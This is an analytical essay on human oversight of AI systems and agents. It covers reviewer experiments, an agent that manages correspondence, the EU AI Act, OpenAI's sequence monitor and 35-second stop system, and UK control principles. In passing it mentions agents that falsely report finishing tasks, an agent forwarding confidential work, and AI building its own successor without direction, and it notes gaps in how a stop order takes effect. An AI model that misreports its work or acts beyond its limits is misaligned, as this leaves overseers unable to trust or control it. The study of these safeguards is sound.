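The experiments are also mainly about people in the loop. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. This is poor evidence about whether someone on the loop, who watches error rates across thousands of cases, would do better. Schlicker and colleagues think hospitals and developers may be better placed than a busy doctor to notice a malfunction, because they can monitor many cases at once. That is plausible, but their experiment did not test it.

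Evidence from deployed systems is harder to obtain. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes a field experiment in which a real judge received risk scores in randomly selected cases. Randomisation separates the effect of the scores from differences between defendants. Such an experiment measures whether advice changes decisions, but researchers would need a further test to learn whether the judge notices when the advice is wrong. Michigan's MiDAS figures concern real errors and show fewer false fraud findings where humans reviewed the cases, but nobody assigned those cases at random.

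### What the evidence implies for each definition

The evidence weakens definitions by causal role but does not rule them out. Such a definition identifies who could have stopped an error, which an investigator needs to know, but it is a poor guide to how many errors that person will stop. A regulator who uses one of these definitions to protect people should therefore also require evidence of how well the person stops errors.

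Definitions by effect fit the evidence better, but they need to specify what the results of oversight are compared with. The usual comparison is with the harm the AI would do unsupervised. By that measure, the heart-sound participants failed in the first block and succeeded in the other three. But in those three blocks they did worse than people classifying the sounds without AI, so patients would have been safer with the system switched off. Schlicker and colleagues mention both comparisons as possible criteria for success. An inspector should make both and test overseers on a malfunctioning system as well as a normal one.

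The detection rates also limit what a legal minimum can achieve. If a law required each reviewer to catch 90% of errors, few of the people in these studies would come close. An office could meet such a strict standard only by improving the software or adding other safeguards, and the law should count those toward compliance.

Green and Chen's loan experiment supports defining oversight by reasons rather than by error counts alone, since a score can change which reasons people act on while making their predictions more accurate. Definitions by reasons also include a tracing condition, which requires someone to understand what the system can do. Most of the heart-sound participants did not notice that the AI had stopped working, so reviewing its outputs had not given them that understanding. An office that wants to meet the condition therefore needs someone who sees how the system performs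 across many cases.

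## Whether the definitions still work for AI agents

In most experiments on human reviewers, people judge one output at a time. An AI agent is harder to review because it pursues a goal through many actions. It plans the steps, uses tools such as email or a web browser, and often acts without asking anyone first.

Baum and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a secretary agent, an AI agent that manages correspondence for the head of a university research group. It sorts messages, drafts replies, arranges or declines meetings, and passes on whatever needs her attention. It handles dozens of items an hour. At 40 an hour, it would handle 320 in an eight-hour day. If she checked each one for 90 seconds, the time the benefits caseworker has for a flag, the checking would take all eight hours, and she would have little reason to use the agent.

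She could look at the week's totals instead, but they may come too late. In one version, the agent declines meetings for sensible reasons, such as a slot already taken. Students tend to ask at short notice, so it turns them away more often than it does others. No single refusal looks wrong, and by the time the pattern is visible, the students have gone without supervision. In another version, the agent forwards an unpublished manuscript about half a dozen times, each time for a reason that makes sense on its own. Together the copies breach the confidentiality she owes, and she cannot get them back.

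OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the same problem in real use. The company had given some staff a model trained for long tasks, and such models may act autonomously "over hours, days, or even weeks". Controls on AI assistants commonly block forbidden actions and ask the user to approve sensitive ones. OpenAI found that each step could look acceptable while the sequence led to an outcome nobody would have approved. It paused access and built a system that monitors the whole sequence. The system can pause the session and alert the user, who then decides whether the work continues.

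When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It has since tuned the system to reduce unnecessary interruptions. However, OpenAI gives no figures for how often users approved, refused or stopped anything. Its experience is good evidence that approving single steps can fail, but we can't learn from it how carefully people use the powers they have.

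### Rules beforehand, inspection afterwards

Baum and colleagues propose adding "anticipatory" oversight to live intervention. Before the agent starts, the person it works for writes a "normative agenda" with four kinds of content. For the head of the research group, it might include the following:

| Content | Example |
|---|---|
| Purposes | Keep the correspondence moving, and put students before press requests. |
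| Limits on authority | Do not send unpublished work outside the group. |
| Considerations for unclear cases | Students depend on her more than journalists do. |
| Triggers for asking a human | Ask before declining a third student in one week. |

The agent works within this agenda. Afterwards she inspects what it did, revises the agenda, and starts again. Inspection can reveal commitments she had never written down. She may not realise she expects students to come first until she sees a week in which they did not. The cycle can run at several speeds. The agent might ask her about a doubtful action during a task, she might review its work each day, and she and her colleagues might look for patterns once a term.

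A human secretary learns an employer's priorities through training, office habits and conversation. Baum and colleagues argue that an AI agent has no reliable equivalent, so its user has to make those priorities explicit. But the user cannot list every case. For example, the agent may normally decline unsolicited press requests, but it should not decline one from a long-standing collaborator who is writing for a newspaper. The agenda therefore has to include reasons that other reasons can override, which a closed list of rules cannot capture.

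This requires three things of the software. It must be able to represent such reasons with their exceptions. It must record enough about each action for a person to compare the agent's conduct with the agenda, while keeping the record short enough for a person to read. It must also apply her revisions promptly, without a full retraining each time.

The approach applies the definition of control by reasons, because the agenda gives the agent the distant reasons that its behaviour should track. It also allows live intervention. The agent has to wait for her before declining a third student, which makes her a gate for that one decision.

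### Who has to answer for the agent

Baum and colleagues hold that the head of the group must answer for harm within the scope of her role even if she did nothing wrong, which they call "strict moral answerability". Answering means giving reasons, which is different from accepting blame. If a student asks why she had no supervision for a month, the head could justify the refusals as correct, or concede that they were wrong but offer an excuse, such as a gap in the agenda that she could not reasonably have noticed. She is open to blame only if she can do neither. The student is entitled to ask because the agenda was supposed to protect her interests, and she remains so even if nobody can reconstruct how the agent reached its decisions.

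The philosopher David Shoemaker would object that people are answerable only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did. Nobody has that opportunity when a leak is unforeseeable. Maximilian Kiener, one of the paper's authors, replies that the head had an earlier opportunity, when she could take precautions against leaks in general. His reply is plausible for someone who chose to use the agent and set its limits. It would be much less fair to hold a benefits caseworker answerable on the same grounds if the caseworker's employer had chosen the agent and written its agenda.

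The paper also classifies what can go wrong, and who must answer for each failure:

| Failure | Example | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The agenda omits student supervision. | The head of the group |
| Translation | The software turns her priorities into a crude list and loses the exceptions. | The provider |
| Compliance | The software holds the right limit, but the agent sends the manuscript anyway. | The provider |
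| Inspection | Nobody compares the agent's work with the agenda. | The head, or the provider if the records are unreadable |
| None of these | A leak occurs that no reasonable precaution would have prevented. | The head, without blame |

On this account, two parties can each be fully answerable for the same harm, because they don't have to divide responsibility between them. That deals with the worry that nobody is responsible for what an agent does. But as Baum and colleagues acknowledge, it does not settle who pays, so both parties could give a claimant a good explanation without compensating them.

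The classification is useful only if someone can tell which failure occurred. Baum and colleagues cite a study in which researchers attacked working agents and found eleven kinds of failure. Some agents reported finishing tasks that they had not finished. The head of the group should therefore check the agent's account against her calendar and sent mail. Baum and colleagues think that present agents probably do not meet their three demands, and that organisations should postpone high-risk uses that need anticipatory oversight until agents meet them.

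### Over the loop, or just design

Other researchers have a different name for this role. Singh and Szajnfarber's five-way classification includes a "human over the loop". Baum and colleagues quote a later review that describes such people as "in a position of power with respect to system goals and constraints". They believe this category identifies the same kind of involvement as the anticipatory form of being on the loop in Baum and Laux's scheme.

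The two overlap, but a manager who wrote a policy three years ago and has never looked at the results could also hold a position of power. Baum and Laux exclude that manager because they count limits set in advance as human involvement only if someone sets them during the system's working life, for a particular use, and can inspect the results and revise the limits. A choice that nobody can revisit is ordinary design. Their definition is more useful to a regulator because an inspector can ask when somebody last changed the limits and why.

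### Whether this is still oversight

Strawson's complaint about changing the subject applies here too. If nobody watches the agent while it works, "oversight" may be an old name for something else. But people commonly say that a manager oversees a secretary without reading every letter. Setting priorities, checking results and correcting course is a familiar kind of oversight. It requires continued checking, so a manager who sets priorities and then goes away for a year is not overseeing anyone.

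An agenda, which sets an agent's limits in advance, can serve the same purpose as watching the agent if the aim is to reduce errors or to have someone answer for them. But it cannot meet a benefits claimant's wish to have a person consider her case. Baum and Laux point out that only someone who can intervene before a decision takes effect can become necessary to that particular decision. An agenda's limits apply to the process as a whole. Article 22 of the GDPR would therefore normally still apply if an agent stopped benefit payments under an agenda.

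### The argument from Article 14

Baum and colleagues argue that anticipatory oversight is compatible with the AI Act and may be necessary to comply with it. Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system, whether or not it is an agent. Live intervention alone cannot achieve this with agents, because it is either too frequent to leave them any autonomy or too coarse to prevent harm that builds up.

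They then match their three demands to the abilities listed in Article 14(4). Readable records help people monitor the system and detect anomalies. An agenda that expresses reasons helps them interpret its output. The ability to revise the agenda, together with alarms and procedures for handing control back to a person, helps them override or stop the system.

The match is only partly convincing. Article 14(4)(d) concerns the power to override an output "in any particular situation", but a revised agenda changes only what the agent does next. That power has to come from the alarms and handovers, which are live intervention. The argument therefore supports the combination that Baum and colleagues recommend, but a company could not use it to defend an agenda alone. The argument also leaves out paragraph 4(b), on automation bias, which is a significant gap because someone reading an agent's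 own summary of its week may trust it as readily as the caseworker trusts a risk score.

The division of duties is another problem, because Article 14 binds the provider, but the deployer knows what the agenda should contain. Baum and colleagues suggest that writing the agenda could fall under the deployer's duties in Article 26, while the provider would have to make an agent that can follow one. But a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, with all the provider's duties, and it is unclear whether writing an agenda could count as such a modification. A benefits office might therefore keep its agenda vague to avoid becoming the provider.

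Their account of responsibility also covers only one person who supervises one or more agents. It would need further work to cover several people who share the supervision, or an organisation that is itself in charge. High-risk systems typically belong to banks, employers and public bodies, so the account still needs much work before it can be applied to the AI Act.

### The charge of an illusion

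Critics could say that anticipatory oversight produces impressive documents but little control. A company could write an agenda, schedule inspections and file the revisions without changing how the agent behaves. Baum and colleagues accept that nothing in their proposal prevents this, but reply that three features make illusory oversight easier to recognise: a real agenda contains reasons as well as rules, a real inspection covers patterns across many actions, and the person in charge must answer for harm whether or not they followed the procedures.

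The first two features could help an inspector. The inspector could take a simulated message, replace the journalist with a student, and see whether the agent's reply changes as it should under the agenda. To test the human, the inspector could insert a week of fake records in which the agent turned away most students, and see whether the head of the group notices. This would extend planted errors from single outputs to patterns.

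The third feature, the duty to answer, is much weaker. It applies whether or not anyone carried out the inspections properly, so it cannot help anyone tell whether the arrangement works before harm occurs. It gives the person in charge a reason to take the inspections seriously, though perhaps a small one if all they risk is having to explain themselves.

People may not be good at inspecting patterns. The tutors in Faas and colleagues' study were bored within a semester, and most participants in the heart-sound experiment missed their AI's decline. Baum and colleagues list as an open question how many actions a person can inspect before their attention fades. Until someone measures this, their proposal is a reasonable design for overseeing agents, but not evidence that such oversight works.

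### Which definitions stretch and which break

A definition that requires a human in the loop does not work if it applies to every action, because having to approve each one leaves no reason to use an agent. It still works for a few chosen actions, such as sending confidential files or stopping a payment. Regulators can reduce the number of approvals by requiring them only when something changes for a person, and not for the agent's internal steps. The secretary agent would still have up to 320 items a day that need approval, so the head of the group would also have to pick out those that could do serious or irreversible harm.

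A definition that requires someone on the loop can easily be extended to AI agents, perhaps too easily. If setting limits beforehand is enough, almost every user who can edit an agent's instructions is on the loop. Baum and Laux narrow this by requiring that people can inspect and revise the limits, but people who can inspect them may not do so.

Definitions by effect apply more widely, because an inspector can measure harm over a week as well as in a single case. Gaube and colleagues already include oversight that uses combined data "over days or weeks" to prevent future harm. But suppose the secretary agent declines 60 meetings in a week, 36 of them with students, and each refusal is defensible. An inspector who checked the refusals one by one would find no errors. To find the harm, somebody must first decide how many students the agent may turn away, and no file with a known answer can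 settle that.

Definitions by reasons fit agents best in principle, because they do not require anyone to watch each action. They are also the hardest to verify, because an agent with access to email and the web may encounter situations that no test covered. The tracing condition also becomes harder to satisfy, because the company that built a general-purpose agent may know nothing about the research group, and the head of the group may know very little about the agent's weaknesses. One of them has to learn enough about both the agent and the group's work to take responsibility for how the agent is used.

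For agents, a regulator would do better to combine definitions than choose one. It could require human approval for a short list of dangerous actions, an agenda with regular inspections for the rest, and measured results for both.

### Thirty-five seconds and "always"

In November 2026, OpenAI announced a central system for tracking and stopping the jobs that its models run in its research infrastructure. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds "of a decision to intervene", and the output also stops if the system goes down.

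凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, explains how OpenAI's Control Room system works. To continue a job, the software must keep requesting output from the model. Each request triggers a check on whether the job still has permission to run, and a stop order removes that permission. The order can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the system temporarily stores earlier permissions, and OpenAI wants to eliminate this delay. The system covers all research jobs that use OpenAI's most advanced models, while public services have separate arrangements.

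This promise can be tested, since OpenAI would have broken it if even one covered job produced output for a minute after the order. But the time limit runs only from the order. If an agent acts once a second and the order to stop it comes after ten minutes, it takes 600 actions before the order and at most 35 afterwards. Such a delay is a realistic concern, since *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* (Olivier, 2026) mentions an earlier alert at OpenAI that did not lead to the expected halt. Stopping the model's output also does not undo what an agent has already done, and may not end a program it has started elsewhere.

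It is also not strictly a promise of human oversight. 凤凰网 reports that a monitoring model can pause a job directly, so a person need not make the decision to intervene. An automatic stop is probably safer when seconds matter, but it leaves open who checks the monitoring model.

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, made a much broader demand, that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He wants countries to agree on four principles. The first is that AI does what we want and that we can tell when it is going wrong and step in. The other three concern openness about risks, independent checks and beneficial use. The transcript published by Byrne (*Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026) adds that there must be control "at every level".

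The statement does not specify which humans must have control, how quickly they must notice a problem, or what would count as losing control. It therefore gives different answers from OpenAI's promise in several cases:

| Case | Would it break OpenAI's promise? | Would it break the UK principle? |
|---|---|---|
| A research job continues for a minute after a stop order. | Yes | Probably, though the principle sets no time limit |
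| An agent does harm for an hour before anyone notices. | No, because nobody has ordered a stop | Probably, because people could not tell that it was going wrong |
| A secretary agent works for a week under an agenda, without approvals. | No, the promise does not cover it | Unclear |
| AI develops its own successor without human direction. | No, if the jobs stop on command | Yes, on the most natural reading |

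The last case was Burnham's main concern. The UK's AI Security Institute had just advised, with high uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Unlike OpenAI's promise, the UK principle covers that danger. But governments could all accept the principle and still disagree about the secretary agent, because one might define control as approving what the agent does and another as being able to stop it.

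The Prime Minister's Office says that the AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. Those standards could make the principle testable by breaking it into separate requirements, as OpenAI did with one small part of it. For each kind of system, they could specify what people must be able to notice, how soon they must be able to notice it, who may then order the system to stop, and how quickly it must stop, which is the only one of these that OpenAI's figure covers.
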